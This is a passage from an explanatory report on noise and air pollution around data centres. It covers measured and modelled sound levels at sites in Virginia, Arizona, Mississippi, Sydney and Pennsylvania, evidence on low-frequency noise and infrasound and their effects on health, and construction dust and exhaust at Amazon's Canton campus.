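After the retrofit, average levels were still about 60 to 63 dB(C), and tones remained, with the strongest at 70 to 130 hertz. JLARC reported in 2024 that residents had noticed the noise reduction, but that as of October Amazon had not resolved the problem to everyone's satisfaction.

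Great Oak is the best-documented American case, but the evidence is still weak. The most widely quoted levels come from residents' meters, and Bray and Dominici could not establish which frequency weighting the meters used. Nobody had properly measured the background noise either. The 10 dB improvement after the retrofit is probably more reliable than the levels, since an error that was the same before and after would cancel out. Lyver also built a computer model of noise across the county and reported that it matched readings at Tanner Way to within 1.5 dB(A). But Tanner Way was one of the sites used to build the model, so the match is not an independent test.

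In Chandler, Arizona, people living near a CyrusOne data centre complained of a constant hum, and some tried earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones. The tone was at 630 to 1,000 hertz, much higher than at other sites with frequency data. A city official put the general background near Chandler's data centres at about 45 to 50 dB. A-weighting cannot explain why the level looked modest, because meters set to dB(A) register sound at those frequencies almost in full. A steady tone can evidently bother people at a level that would be unremarkable for traffic.

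### Turbines at Southaven and Sterling

In August 2026 WPLN News, a public radio newsroom in Nashville, counted roughly 60 to 70 gas turbines at the xAI campus on the border between Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi. EESI's figure of 27 is probably older. If the turbines were equally loud and equally far from a house, the increase would have raised the noise there by about 4 dB.

The mayor's noise readings at Southaven ranged from 39 to 70 dB(A), a more than thousandfold difference in sound energy. Spot checks by a local television station gave 42 to 65 dB(A), while a lawsuit alleges more than 70 at the property lines of homes. These figures could all be accurate, since the distance, the wind and the number of turbines running would differ between readings. The mayor said that xAI met the city's requests after work to reduce the noise, but residents disputed this.

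Jason Haley, who can just see the campus wall from a back garden in Southaven, told WPLN that the sound was unlike white noise: "It's a feeling." Haley described a sense of pressure indoors and ran box fans to drown out the sound. In July xAI said that it would finish about 40 permanent turbines, which are supposedly quieter, and remove the temporary ones in a year. Haley was not optimistic, having heard in November that the noise would improve within a week.

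On-site turbines run continuously at a Vantage data centre in Sterling, Virginia. A county supervisor measured 51 to 53 dB(A) at a residential property line, just below the local limit of 55. If that level held day and night, the day-night level would be 57 to 59 dB, above the Environmental Protection Agency's 1974 threshold of 55 for annoyance. The site could therefore comply with the ordinance and still bother many neighbours. Neighbours have complained of a hum and vibration.

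### SYD05

The most careful survey in the record, described in *Operational Noise Verification Report* (Danon, 2025), was done at Microsoft's SYD05 data centre near Sydney. Regulators in New South Wales required Microsoft to commission an independent noise check within three months of opening the site. Consultants visited for 90 minutes around midday in December, the Australian summer. They checked the calibration of their meters before and after the visit, and subtracted background noise from the results.

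The site has 480 air-handling units, which draw in outside air through slatted openings called louvres. The consultants walked round the site to choose one of the loudest units, and measured 59 dB(A) at its louvre, 57 at one metre and 53 at four metres. Two transformers together produced 56 dB(A) at two metres. A generator engine running without a load produced 75 to 77 dB(A) at one metre.

The consultants could not measure the data centre's noise at the nearest homes because traffic and other industry drowned it out at that distance. Instead, they calculated it from readings taken beside the machines, and predicted 30 and 32 dB(A) at two locations representing the worst-affected homes, where the limits were 36 and 50 dB(A). The result applies to that load, weather and distance, and the same equipment might be plainly audible to homes right next to a site.

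### Complaints select the noisy sites

Noise levels can be modest even where people complain. JLARC's readings in such places ranged from 40 to 59 dB(A), including traffic and other background sound. Nearly all were below the local limits, which are 55 or 60 dB in Virginia's three main data-centre counties. JLARC concluded that the noise was not loud enough to damage hearing, and that residents objected mainly because it was constant.

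Local staff took those readings because residents had complained, so they are weak evidence about typical data centres. JLARC found that at least 15 Virginia sites, about 10% of those operating, had made noise that neighbours considered a problem. Most of the others might be quiet, or they might be far from homes, since over 60% of Virginia's data centres are more than 500 feet from residential land. Bray and Dominici point out that readers can't tell from the published record which sites are quiet and which have never been measured. They also found almost nothing on Google, Meta or Oracle, so it isn't possible to tell from the record whether Amazon and Microsoft are noisier than their rivals.

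Surveys done for developers can understate noise. Epsilon reported that cooling equipment at the Georgia site was "essentially inaudible" at all three sound meters. But it also disclosed that the building was drawing 120 kilowatts, less than 5% of its design load of about 2,600, and that heavy construction next door dominated the daytime readings. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the same cooling plant would sound at full load, and weaker still for a campus hundreds of times larger.

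### The "96 decibels" claim

An EESI article says that thousands of servers can raise noise levels inside a computing warehouse to 96 decibels. Social-media posts often say instead that data centres expose their neighbours to 96 decibels around the clock. The article also warns that some data centres stand within 50 feet of homes, and readers could easily combine its two statements.

Other sources place such levels indoors. CC Techgroup, a technology vendor, puts the level near servers above 90 dB(A), and Bray and Dominici cite trade reports of 85 to 95 dB(A) in the aisles of air-cooled halls. These levels apply to people working inside. The small city of Linn Valley, Kansas, made the same point in a guide for residents, *Data Center Noise and Infrasound*, describing the claim of 96 decibels 24 hours a day as misleading.

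A rough calculation shows how implausible it is. To produce 96 dB(A) at 500 feet, a data centre would need a sound power level of about 148 dB(A). That would take about 1.5 million horsepower of fans by the cooling-tower rule, using 1.1 gigawatts of electricity. Even 50 feet away, it would take almost 15,000 horsepower of fans at a single point. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) recommends that workers hear no more than 85 dB(A) on average over eight hours. At 96 dB(A), a worker would reach that limit in less than 40 minutes, and neighbours exposed constantly would be losing their hearing.

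### The readings in *The Cloud Next Door*

*The Cloud Next Door* (2025), a study of data centres in Northern Virginia by Ngata, Bashir and colleagues, reported much lower figures of 28.0 dB in an Ashburn neighbourhood about 60 metres from a data centre and 22.3 dB in another about 3 kilometres from one. If these are ordinary sound levels, suburban Ashburn would be quieter than a library, even beside a data centre.

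The likely explanation is in the units. According to Elzo Brito dos Santos Filho (2026), in *Data Centers: The Error of Generalizing Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts*, the readings are time-weighted averages from a NIOSH smartphone app. This measure spreads the noise that a worker hears over an eight-hour shift:

Time-weighted average = Leq + 10 log₁₀(minutes measured / 480)

For a 15-minute measurement, the correction is −15 dB. If both readings lasted 15 minutes, the actual average levels were about 43 dB near the data centre and 37 dB farther away, which would be much more plausible. But Ngata and colleagues did not report how long, how often or at what time of day they measured, or which frequency weighting they used.

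The 5.7 dB difference between the neighbourhoods is also unreliable. If the measurement near the data centre lasted 3.7 times as long as the other, the formula alone would produce the whole difference. Even with equal durations, two readings could not separate the data centre's noise from that of a nearby road. Santos Filho mainly argues that foreign evidence should not decide the case for or against data centres in Brazil, and the paper is generally favourable to building them there, but its criticism of the measurements holds regardless. The two readings are not evidence that data centres are quiet, or that this one raised the noise nearby by 5.7 dB.

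### Does liquid cooling make AI sites quieter?

Liquid cooling should make a data centre quieter, at least indoors. Liquid carries far more heat than the same volume of air, so the servers need fewer fans, or none if operators immerse them in fluid. Server halls with liquid cooling run at 65 to 75 dB(A), about 20 dB below air-cooled ones, according to trade and vendor accounts. But neighbours hear the outdoor fans, which liquid-cooled sites usually still need.

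Bray and Dominici estimate that the noisiest air-cooled designs emit 15 to 30 dB more sound power than designs that remove or greatly shrink the main banks of fans. They base this range on estimates for individual pieces of equipment. Nobody has measured the difference between two operating data centres with similar loads, or at the homes beside them. Bray and Dominici consider cooling design the most likely predictor of a site's noise, but they warn that the gap could be much smaller in practice.

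Larger sites could also cancel much of the benefit of liquid cooling. A site that removes ten times as much heat with the same type of equipment is about 10 dB louder. If liquid cooling cut outdoor noise by 10 dB, a 1,000-megawatt campus with it would be about as loud as a 100-megawatt campus without it. On-site turbines would add noise that liquid cooling does not reduce.

Early complaints suggest that liquid cooling does not guarantee quiet. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which cools its chips with liquid, began operating in June 2026. *Microsoft sued by neighbors over "unreasonable" AI datacenter noise* (Endicott, 2026) reports that within weeks neighbours were complaining of a constant low-frequency hum that disturbed their sleep. *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* (Freedman, 2026) describes the hum as hard to measure. These are allegations in a dispute,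 and an air-cooled campus of the same size might have been worse. To settle the matter, Bray and Dominici propose recording at least a week of continuous night-time noise at three to five named sites with different types of cooling.

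## How the sound reaches homes and what it does to people

Cooling towers with 1,000 horsepower of fans, which emit about 116 dB(A) of sound power, would produce 58 dB(A) at a house 300 metres away and 52 dB(A) at 600 metres if the sound did nothing but spread out:

116 − 20 log₁₀(300) − 8 ≈ 58

116 − 20 log₁₀(600) − 8 ≈ 52

These levels fall on either side of the 55 dB(A) limit in Sterling, Virginia, so a difference of a few decibels could determine whether such a plant complies.

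The actual level also depends on the air, the ground, the weather and any obstacles. Consultants usually predict it with the international standard ISO 9613-2, which has a stated accuracy of about ±3 dB. Bray and Dominici allow for an error of 5 to 8 dB at homes, because the weather and the list of machines on a site are also uncertain. The house at 600 metres might therefore get between about 44 and 60 dB(A).

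### Air, barriers and weather

Air turns some of the sound into heat, and high pitches lose much more than low ones. At 10°C and 70% humidity, the standard's figures for this loss are 0.1 dB per kilometre at 63 hertz, 0.4 at 125 hertz, 3.7 at 1,000 hertz and 33 at 4,000 hertz. Over 600 metres, a transformer's hum loses about a quarter of a decibel and a hiss at 4,000 hertz loses 20 dB. A plant that roars and hisses close up can therefore be heard as just a hum half a mile away.

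A wall or earth bank forces sound to bend over the top, and long waves bend more easily than short ones. The standard's formula for the reduction is roughly

Reduction in dB = 10 log₁₀(3 + 20z/λ)

where z is the extra distance that the sound travels to get over the barrier and λ is its wavelength. A 100-hertz hum has a wavelength of 3.4 metres, and a 1,000-hertz whine one of 34 centimetres. A wall that adds half a metre to the path cuts the whine by 15 dB but the hum by less than 8 dB.

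Grass and ploughed soil absorb mainly the middle frequencies, from a few hundred hertz upwards. Low hums reflect off a lawn almost as well as off concrete.

Wind usually blows faster higher up, which bends sound towards the ground downwind of the source and into the sky upwind. A house upwind of a plant can be 10 dB quieter than one at the same distance downwind. Temperature has a similar effect because sound travels faster in warm air. On a sunny afternoon the warmest air is next to the ground, so sound bends upwards. On a clear, calm night the ground cools first and the air above it stays warmer, which is called a temperature inversion, and sound bends down towards the houses. Inversions therefore tend to raise the noise when people are asleep and background noise is lowest. The ISO 9613-2 standard assumes conditions that are moderately favourable for sound to travel, so its predictions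 should cover ordinary nights but may be too low for extreme ones.

### A simulated hum in Beaver County

Hills can affect how sound reaches homes more than the weather does. Buxton (2026), in *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center*, simulated how a hum would spread from an AI data centre under construction near the Ohio River in Beaver County, Pennsylvania. The method, finite-difference time-domain modelling, divides the air into small cells and calculates the pressure and movement in each one, a ten-thousandth of a second at a time. Buxton's cells were 17 centimetres across. A three-dimensional grid that fine would have needed far too much computing, so Buxton modelled 180 vertical slices of the landscape through the site, one degree apart. Buxton simulated a burst of 100-hertz sound in each slice and combined the results into a map with a radius of 2.5 kilometres.

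The ground rises sharply on both sides of the river. The hum was louder on those slopes than expected from distance alone, because the slopes face the site and also receive sound reflected from other surfaces. The level dropped considerably behind the slopes, out of sight of the data centre. The map also showed less noise along the low ground by the river, towards the towns of Midland and Beaver, than Buxton thought people might fear.

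Trees and temperature mattered less. The result for trees depended on how much resistance Buxton gave the foliage, but waves 3.4 metres long should pass leaves and twigs almost unhindered. An inversion of 12°C per kilometre, the strongest Buxton simulated, raised the hum by 2 to 3 dB in some places. The effect could sometimes be larger, because on a calm, clear night the air a hundred metres up can be several degrees warmer than the air at the ground, which is a steeper gradient than any in the simulation.

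Every level on the map depends on Buxton's assumption that the hum would measure 100 dB at 10 metres from the centre of the site. The data centre was not yet running, so Buxton had no measurement to base this on. The figure corresponds to a sound power level of 128 dB. Without A-weighting, the cooling-tower rule becomes 95 + 10 log₁₀(fan horsepower), which gives 128 dB for 2,000 horsepower of fans. A large AI site could well have more fan horsepower than that, but the sound would be spread over many frequencies instead of concentrated in one tone.

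If the assumed loudness of the hum is wrong, every level on the map is off by the same amount. If the hum were 85 dB at 10 metres, every point would be 15 dB quieter, but the hillsides would still be the loudest places. The map can help people decide where to put microphones or barriers, but it can't show how loud the data centre will be at a particular home.

### Through the walls

Sound enters a closed house mainly by shaking its walls, roof and windows. A heavy panel is easier to shake slowly than quickly, so a simple wall provides about 6 dB less insulation each time the frequency halves.

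*Health-Based Audible Noise Guidelines Account for Infrasound and Low-Frequency Noise* (Berger, Ashtiani and colleagues, 2015) lists sound levels near a 2.3-megawatt wind turbine of 49 dB(A) and 64 dB(C) outdoors at 305 metres, and 34 dB(A) and 55 dB(C) indoors at 323 metres. The indoor level was about 15 dB lower in dB(A) but only about 9 dB lower in dB(C), which gives more weight to low-frequency sound.

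A room can also strengthen a hum. Sound at 55 hertz has a wavelength of 6.2 metres, so half a wave fits between walls 3.1 metres apart, and the reflections reinforce each other. The hum is then loud beside the walls and weak in the middle of the room. A person in bed with their head against the wall could hear it clearly while an inspector in the centre measured almost nothing. Bray and Dominici recommend taking readings in the corners as well as in the middle of bedrooms.

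### How a site can meet its limit and still hum

Noise ordinances usually apply their dB(A) limits outdoors. Suppose a 1,000-hertz whine and a 100-hertz hum each measure 50 dB(A) outside a house, where the limit is 55 dB(A). A-weighting subtracts 19 dB at 100 hertz, so the hum's unweighted level is about 69 dB. If the house removes 25 dB from the whine and 15 dB from the hum, the whine falls to 25 dB(A) indoors and the hum to 35. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends less than 30 dB(A) in bedrooms at night. Both sounds comply with the ordinance, but only the whine meets the WHO's recommendation.

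As the decibel level rises, the perceived loudness of very deep sounds also increases much more steeply than that of ordinary ones (Van Kamp and van den Berg, 2021, *Health Effects Related to Wind Turbine Sound*). A few decibels can therefore turn a hum that nobody notices into one that is hard to ignore.

A quick test for this problem in the German standard DIN 45680 is to subtract the dB(A) reading from the dB(C) reading. If the difference is about 20 dB or more, dB(A) cannot describe the noise adequately, and the inspector should analyse the low frequencies separately. At the wind turbine, the difference was 14 dB outdoors and 21 dB indoors, so the result can depend on where the inspector takes the readings.

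The test can also miss hums. A pure 55-hertz tone measures about 27 dB higher in dB(C) than in dB(A), but a 120-hertz tone, the pitch of an American transformer's hum, measures less than 17 dB higher. Residents still complained after Amazon replaced its fans at Great Oak, in Virginia, although the outdoor readings of 60 to 63 dB(C) and 48 to 55 dB(A) were then at most 15 dB apart.

Berger and colleagues, several of whom are consultants, argue that dB(A) limits control low-frequency noise well enough near wind turbines. At 480 metres, both low-frequency noise and the dB(A) level were higher with the turbines on than off. Health Canada had also found that dB(C) and dB(A) levels near turbines were so closely correlated, at 0.94, that measuring both added nothing. If the two levels rise and fall together, a strict dB(A) limit also limits the dB(C) level.

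That argument is weaker for data centres. Most of the wind-farm limits that Berger and colleagues list are between 35 and 45 dB(A), whereas the main data-centre counties in Virginia allow 55 or 60. Data centres also vary more in pitch, from tones near 100 hertz at Great Oak to tones near 1,000 hertz in Chandler, Arizona. Homes with the same dB(A) reading outside could therefore have quite different noise inside, which is why some places are adding dB(C) limits.

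### The 55-hertz tone at Great Oak

The best evidence on this problem from beside a data centre comes from Great Oak. *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring* (Nelson, 2025), a preliminary report by an acoustic consultant to Prince William County, describes five nights of measurements in April 2025, well after the fan replacement. Two meters recorded sound at four addresses on two streets.

Most of the dB(A) level came from traffic. It was almost identical at both meters at any given time, and it rose and fell with the traffic. The dB(C) level differed between the meters and did not always follow the traffic, which suggested that the data centre was adding low-frequency noise, perhaps 2 to 4 dB on top of the traffic's. The strongest tone, at 90 hertz, reached 60 to 70 dB or more from about 3 a.m. on weekdays. It was unrelated to the data centre and probably came from a railway yard.

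A fainter tone at 55 hertz was present at every location and at all times, averaging about 51 dB outdoors. A typical house removes only about 12 dB at that pitch, so Nelson estimated 39 dB indoors, equivalent to 14 dB(A). The exact A-weighting curve at 55 hertz gives about 10 dB(A). Both figures are far below the WHO's recommended limit of 30 dB(A), and a meter set to dB(A) would hardly register the tone in a bedroom.

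Nelson nevertheless thought the tone would probably be audible indoors and could be annoying. It must be close to the limit of hearing, since the standard threshold for young adults with normal hearing is about 41 dB at that pitch. But individual thresholds can differ by 10 dB or more, so one person in a household might hear it every night while another never does. The indoor level is also an estimate, and a room that resonates at 55 hertz could make the tone louder.

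Nelson expected the overall noise indoors to be tolerable by day and borderline at night. The county's ordinance uses a single spot measurement, which could not distinguish the data centre's noise from traffic noise.

### Evidence from transport noise

The best evidence on noise and health comes from studies of roads, railways and airports. The WHO's 2018 guidelines for Europe rest on systematic reviews that link transport noise to annoyance, poor sleep and heart disease. Researchers typically ask thousands of people about their sleep or annoyance, calculate the noise at each home, and fit a curve to the results. For example, *Relationships Between Road and Railway Noise Exposure and Self-Reported Sleep Disturbance* (Morinaga, Yokoshima and Morihara, 2025) combines 22 Japanese datasets to relate night-time noise to the share of people whose sleep was badly disturbed, with separate curves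 for roads, ordinary trains and the Shinkansen, Japan's high-speed railway.

The WHO recommends a yearly average of no more than 40 dB(A) outdoors at night, a level meant to protect even children, the elderly and the chronically ill. It considers noise above 55 dB(A) increasingly dangerous to public health. The 1,000 horsepower of fans in the example would produce 58 dB(A) at 300 metres, which is above 55, and 52 dB(A) at 600 metres, which is still above 40. If the sound weakened only by spreading out, it would not fall to 40 dB(A) until 2.5 kilometres away. In practice the distance would usually be shorter, because the ground and nearby buildings reduce the noise and the fans run more slowly on cool nights.

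Curves that relate traffic noise to annoyance and sleep disturbance may not fit data centres. In a Norwegian survey of 90 people, wind-turbine noise was as annoying as road noise 17 to 18 dB louder, and other studies put the difference between 11 and 26 dB, according to van Kamp and van den Berg. If a data centre's constant hum is similarly annoying for its level, a road-traffic curve would greatly underestimate the annoyance. The curve might overestimate sleep disturbance, because traffic wakes people partly through individual events, such as a lorry passing, and a steady fan produces few of those.

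### Evidence on low-frequency noise

Research on low-frequency noise is more limited. According to Bray and Dominici, a systematic review of surveys and similar studies found a consistent link between this noise and annoyance, but only suggestive evidence of an effect on sleep. Laboratory and field studies indicate that low-frequency and tonal noise can annoy people at dB(A) levels that look harmless.

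Wind-turbine research seems to contradict this. In studies published up to mid-2020, van Kamp and van den Berg found no sign that the low-frequency part of turbine noise annoys people more than the rest of it. The two findings may be compatible, because turbine noise is mostly a broad, rhythmic swish, whereas fans and transformers produce steady tones.

Evidence that this kind of noise harms sleep is weak, even in very large studies. Danish researchers looked at prescriptions for sleep medication at more than 580,000 addresses. Where outdoor turbine noise averaged at least 42 dB(A) at night, people were 14% more likely to collect one, but the confidence interval ran from 2% less likely to 33% more likely. Among people over 65 in homes with the most indoor low-frequency noise, the increase was 37%, with an even wider confidence interval.

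In *Low-Frequency Noise* (2023), Erdélyi, Fuermaier and colleagues surveyed 190 people, nearly all in the Netherlands, who reported hearing low-frequency noise in daily life. Respondents commonly described poor sleep, fatigue and annoyance, and said the noise affected their housing, work and relationships. Most of their attempts to stop or escape it had failed.

The survey shows how badly these people feel affected, but it can't show that sound from outside is the cause. They volunteered through a Dutch foundation for people with such complaints, and the researchers took no sound measurements. A fifth had a diagnosis of tinnitus, a ringing or humming that arises in the hearing system itself, and another 9% suspected they had it. The comparison group excluded anyone with tinnitus or a psychiatric disorder, while 17% of the people with complaints had a psychiatric diagnosis. Some of the difference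 in health between the groups therefore came from how they were selected.

A follow-up questionnaire found similar problems among people outside the foundation. Erdelyi, Fuermaier and colleagues (2024), in *Subjective Complaints and Coping Strategies of Individuals with Reported Low-Frequency Noise Perceptions*, compared 181 recruited complainants with 239 people from a general sample who also reported being troubled by low-frequency noise, and with 410 who did not. Both troubled groups reported more severe symptoms than the untroubled group. On some measures of sleep, fatigue and stress, the troubled people from the general sample reported problems as severe as those of the recruited complainants, or worse.

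People's reports of their sleep often differ from instrument recordings. Erdelyi and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants said they slept worse with low-frequency noise, while the movement sensors they wore indicated they had slept better. An experiment that recorded brain waves found no significant difference. Nobody has yet explained the mismatch. People may rate their sleep as worse when something annoys them, or the instruments may miss disturbances that people notice.

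The noise may also affect thinking. Liang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of low-frequency noise exposure on cognitive function*, pooled eight experiments and found no clear effect on attention, memory or executive functions. People did worse on harder tasks such as logical reasoning, by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 36th percentile. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.07 to 0.67. The experiments also used sounds such as recordings from an armoured vehicle and motorway noise at 75 dB(A), far louder than data centre noise inside a home.

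### Evidence on data centres

Nobody has established whether data-centre noise makes people ill. Bray and Dominici searched the medical and scientific literature through July 2026 and found no epidemiological study of the question, neither a one-time survey nor a study that followed residents over time. They call the health risk a hypothesis. It is a reasonable one because data-centre noise is constant, tonal and low-pitched, and continues at night, but all the evidence for it comes from other sources of noise.

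Reports published since then have not settled the matter. A report for Pima County, Arizona, on possible health effects stressed the need for more research, according to Cree's *Pima County probes potential data center health risks* (2026). Scioto Analysis' *Noise Pollution from Data Centers* (2026) estimates that data-centre noise exceeds typical night-time suburban levels at 310,000 residential parcels in Ohio, about 8% of the state's total. The estimate covers exposure, not illness, and like Buxton's map it depends on how loud the data centres are.

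Residents' accounts are consistent with the low-frequency research. Scioto Analysis lists sleep deprivation, headaches, pressure in the ears and anxiety among the symptoms they report. In The Star's *The cloud has sound* (2026), people living near data centres blamed a constant low-frequency vibration for harm to their health and homes. In a 2026 survey described in Quiet Communities' *Is data center noise a health hazard?* (2026), 83% of respondents near data centres or cryptocurrency mines could hear the noise indoors. But the survey had only 103 self-selected respondents, from 11 states, and Quiet Communities campaigns against noise. The survey is better evidence that the sound gets into some homes than of how many homes it affects.

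A proper study of how the noise affects health would be hard to design. Developers often build where land is cheap, near households that may already be poorer and less healthy. Residents who can afford to leave may do so, and those who stay may already have been in worse health. People near gas turbines or diesel generators also breathe the exhaust, and Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid note that no one has examined how closely air pollution and noise are correlated around data centres. If a survey simply compared people near a data centre with people farther away, the effects of poverty or fumes could therefore be mistaken for effects of the noise.

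### Infrasound

Some residents and campaigners also blame infrasound, which is too deep for most people to hear. Most of the relevant research is about wind turbines, and people living near them have made the same claim for years.

Turbines produce infrasound, but very little of it reaches homes. Berger and colleagues measured it inside three houses 450 to 900 metres from the nearest turbine and found levels below the threshold of hearing. Other studies they reviewed found similar levels with and without turbines, since wind, traffic and household machines also produce infrasound.

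Experiments have mostly found that infrasound has no effect on the body. Van Kamp and van den Berg describe a Finnish project in which 70 of 1,351 people surveyed, about 5%, attributed symptoms to infrasound from wind farms. The researchers recorded turbine noise in empty houses 1.5 kilometres from a wind farm and played the samples with the most infrasound to volunteers. Volunteers with such symptoms couldn't tell when infrasound was present and found it no more annoying than the others did. The infrasound did not change anyone's heart rate or skin conductance, which are measures of stress.

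In a German experiment, 44 people were exposed to silence and four kinds of infrasound, some strong enough to perceive, for half an hour each. Many found the infrasound annoying, but their blood pressure, heart rate, brain waves and balance did not change. People with a history of trouble with infrasound at home reacted no differently from the others.

In one study, however, researchers played a 12-hertz tone to 14 young people at 2 dB below each person's hearing threshold, and brain scans showed activity in regions involved in hearing, emotion and conflict. Van Kamp and van den Berg want to see the effect repeated before drawing conclusions. The tone was also only just inaudible, whereas infrasound from turbines is much further below the threshold at people's homes.

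All these tests were short, whereas data-centre neighbours worry about years of exposure. In the longest experiment, one of the eight in the review by Liang and colleagues, 38 people had devices in their bedrooms for several weeks. Some devices emitted a 6-hertz tone at 80 to 90 dB for eight hours a night, and the rest were dummies. The people with dummies did better on most measures of mental performance. The differences were not statistically significant, but a group of 38 is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

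None of these experiments used infrasound from a data centre. Gas turbines are probably the strongest source of infrasound at data centres, so the wind-farm results apply less well to sites such as Southaven, Mississippi, where the xAI turbines run. Most complaints can be explained without infrasound, because the low tones that Bray and Dominici collected from data centres are mostly between 70 and 140 hertz, well within hearing. Audible sound can also cause a feeling of pressure, such as Jason Haley described in Southaven. In a small Japanese test with tones of 16 to 50 hertz, people began to feel vibration in their heads at 6 to 15 dB above their hearing threshold.

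Expectation may explain some of the symptoms. People who believe that a sound will harm them can feel ill as a result, a response known as the nocebo effect. According to a review cited by van Kamp and van den Berg, this is the likely cause of many complaints about wind turbines. It is a poorer explanation for complaints about data centres whose tones other people can record.

### Construction noise compared with a constant hum

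A construction site and a data centre with the same day-night sound level can affect their neighbours differently, because a site that stops work in the evening leaves people quiet hours to sleep in.

In a survey of almost 4,000 residents of three Dutch cities, described by van Kamp and van den Berg, construction noise annoyed more people than low hums did. Hums from sources such as ventilators highly annoyed 7% of residents, while the figures for construction, road traffic, mopeds and neighbours ranged from 13 to 22%. These figures partly reflect how many people live within earshot of each source, so they don't show which is worse for somebody who hears both. At night, the hums annoyed people more where there was less traffic noise to cover them. The same data centre could therefore annoy residents more on a quiet rural road than beside a motorway.

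Night-time construction noise is probably worse for sleep than a hum of the same average level. Buxton notes that the research linking noise to disturbed sleep and raised blood pressure mostly concerns intermittent or sudden sounds, which data centres do not usually make in routine operation. A night-time concrete pour, like those in Conover, North Carolina, produces irregular noise from engines, alarms and voices.

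People may also fail to get used to a hum. In a Swedish laboratory, 50 people spent one quiet night and one night with recorded wind-turbine noise. On the noisy night, dreaming sleep began about 17 minutes later and lasted 11 minutes less, while other measures did not change. Participants who already lived near turbines rated their sleep worse than the others did on both nights, the opposite of what we would expect if they had got used to the noise, though their poor sleep may have had other causes. A German survey found that the share of residents with symptoms from turbine noise fell from 10% to 7% over time, but a third of the participants had dropped out by then, so it is unclear whether the rest had adapted.

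Long exposure might make people more sensitive to the noise. Nelson suggested that the louder noise of earlier years at Great Oak could be amplifying annoyance now, because residents had learned to pick out the data centre's sound from the traffic. If so, operators have reason to fix noise before neighbours start listening for it, since a site that is quiet when it opens would get fewer complaints than one that reaches the same level after two loud years.

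In one experiment, participants who felt they had no control reported more stress after low-frequency noise, whether or not they were sensitive to it, according to Erdelyi and colleagues. Hums are unusually hard to control because people often cannot tell where they come from, insulation does little, and others in the same house may not hear them. Masking sounds reduced the severity of complaints for most participants in one pilot study, and relaxation or cognitive behavioural therapy has helped some people. In one of the therapy studies, however, the share of participants who worried about the noise rose from 67% to 78% after treatment.

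Construction noise is easier for neighbours to understand than the noise of an operating data centre, because they can see the machines and the work should eventually end. The prospect of an end is less reassuring on a campus where one building follows another for ten years.

According to Erdélyi and colleagues, the noise level explains at most about a third of the variation in annoyance between people, and attitudes, circumstances and other factors explain about another third. Surveys of wind-farm neighbours have found less annoyance among those who thought the planning process was fair, took part in it or benefited financially. Complaints of exclusion in Conover suggest that data centres can fall short in these ways.

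Attitudes to a data centre could be a result of the noise as well as a cause of people's reaction to it, since a person kept awake for months is unlikely to think well of the company responsible. A single survey after a data centre opens cannot separate the two effects. Researchers would need to question the same households before construction, during it and after the computers start. On a campus like New Carlisle, where construction and operation overlap, even that might not show which of them was keeping people awake.

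## Air pollution during construction and operation

People near a data centre breathe dust while crews build it and exhaust once it runs. The dust is coarse, and much of it lands close to the site. Exhaust contains gases and very fine particles that can drift for many miles. The two pollutants that matter most are nitrogen oxides (NOx) and particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres (PM2.5). NOx forms in any hot flame and helps create ozone and PM2.5. PM2.5 can pass through the lungs into the blood.

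### Dust and exhaust from the building site

Dozers and scrapers raise dust as they strip the soil, and wind lifts more from bare ground. Traffic on temporary roads causes a large share of the dust. Heavy, fast vehicles and silty soil make it worse, and damp soil reduces it.

The usual American formula for the total comes from EPA's *Heavy Construction Operations*, a section of AP-42, the Environmental Protection Agency's handbook of emission factors:

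Dust in tons = 1.2 × active acres × months of work

A 100-acre site would therefore produce 120 US tons (2,000 pounds each) a month, or 720 tons over six months of earthworks. If crews had only 40 acres open at a time, it would produce 48 tons a month.

The formula is crude. It rests on a single set of 1974 field studies of the air around apartment and shopping-centre projects. It is best suited to a semi-arid climate, moderately silty soil and a medium pace of work, so it may overstate the dust in rainy Mississippi and understate it where crews work around the clock. It also counts all suspended particles, including many too large to inhale deeply. Even so, the 1995 text is still the final version in EPA's *AP 42, Fifth Edition, Volume I Chapter 13*.

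For a single site, EPA recommends estimating construction dust by adding up the emissions from each operation. A scraper removing topsoil, for example, raises 20.2 pounds of dust per mile, so a fleet that travels a combined 50 miles in a day would raise about half a ton.

Contractors control dust mainly by wetting the ground. EPA gives no single percentage for how well this works, but planners commonly assume that thorough watering twice a day halves the dust. That would bring the 100-acre site down to 60 tons a month. But too much water makes mud, which trucks carry out on their tyres. Once the mud dries on the public road, every passing car can throw it into the air as dust. EPA warns that this may be a far bigger source than the site itself. Watering could therefore do little for the neighbours unless the contractor also sweeps the street.

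Construction machines also emit exhaust. For diesel engines without pollution controls, Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid list a figure equivalent to about 0.2 kilograms of NOx per gallon of fuel. At that rate, twenty machines each burning 10 gallons an hour, ten hours a day, for 22 days a month would emit nearly 10 tons of NOx a month. The cleanest modern engines emit about a tenth as much, so the age of a contractor's machines can affect emissions more than the number of machines.

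### Canton, Mississippi

Both kinds of pollution occur at Amazon's campus in Canton. Johnny Sims, a county constable, lives on the edge of a subdivision called Idlebriar, less than 200 yards from the industrial park where Amazon is building. By early 2026 Sims had lived beside the development for two years. Sims told the Mississippi Free Press that dust had settled on houses, cars and plants, and that heavy traffic had lengthened commutes and kept the family awake.

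Sims's teenage daughter, who has asthma, went to the emergency room several times in 2025 with severe attacks, even though she wore a face covering outdoors. Cynthia Allen, who lives in the same subdivision and represents the area as an alderwoman, said she woke up coughing and wheezing because of dust in the house. René Johnson, a retired schoolteacher who lives across the highway, said residents had heard nothing about the project while officials were planning it.

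These accounts include no dust measurements. Dust is a known asthma trigger, and a house within 200 yards of earthworks is close enough to receive a lot of it. But asthma has many triggers, so one family's hospital visits cannot show how much of the harm came from the site. Residents of Conover, North Carolina, made similar complaints about dust.

Joey Deeson, director of the county development authority that sold Amazon the land, said a non-disclosure agreement had prevented the authority from sharing some details. The authority had given air purifiers to households affected by dust and hired a company to pick up litter, while Amazon had offered residents free fibre internet and car washes. Deeson described the trouble as temporary and expected the dust and traffic to subside as work moved away from the subdivision. Amazon said it aims to minimise disruption. Some news outlets have reported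 construction will end in 2027.

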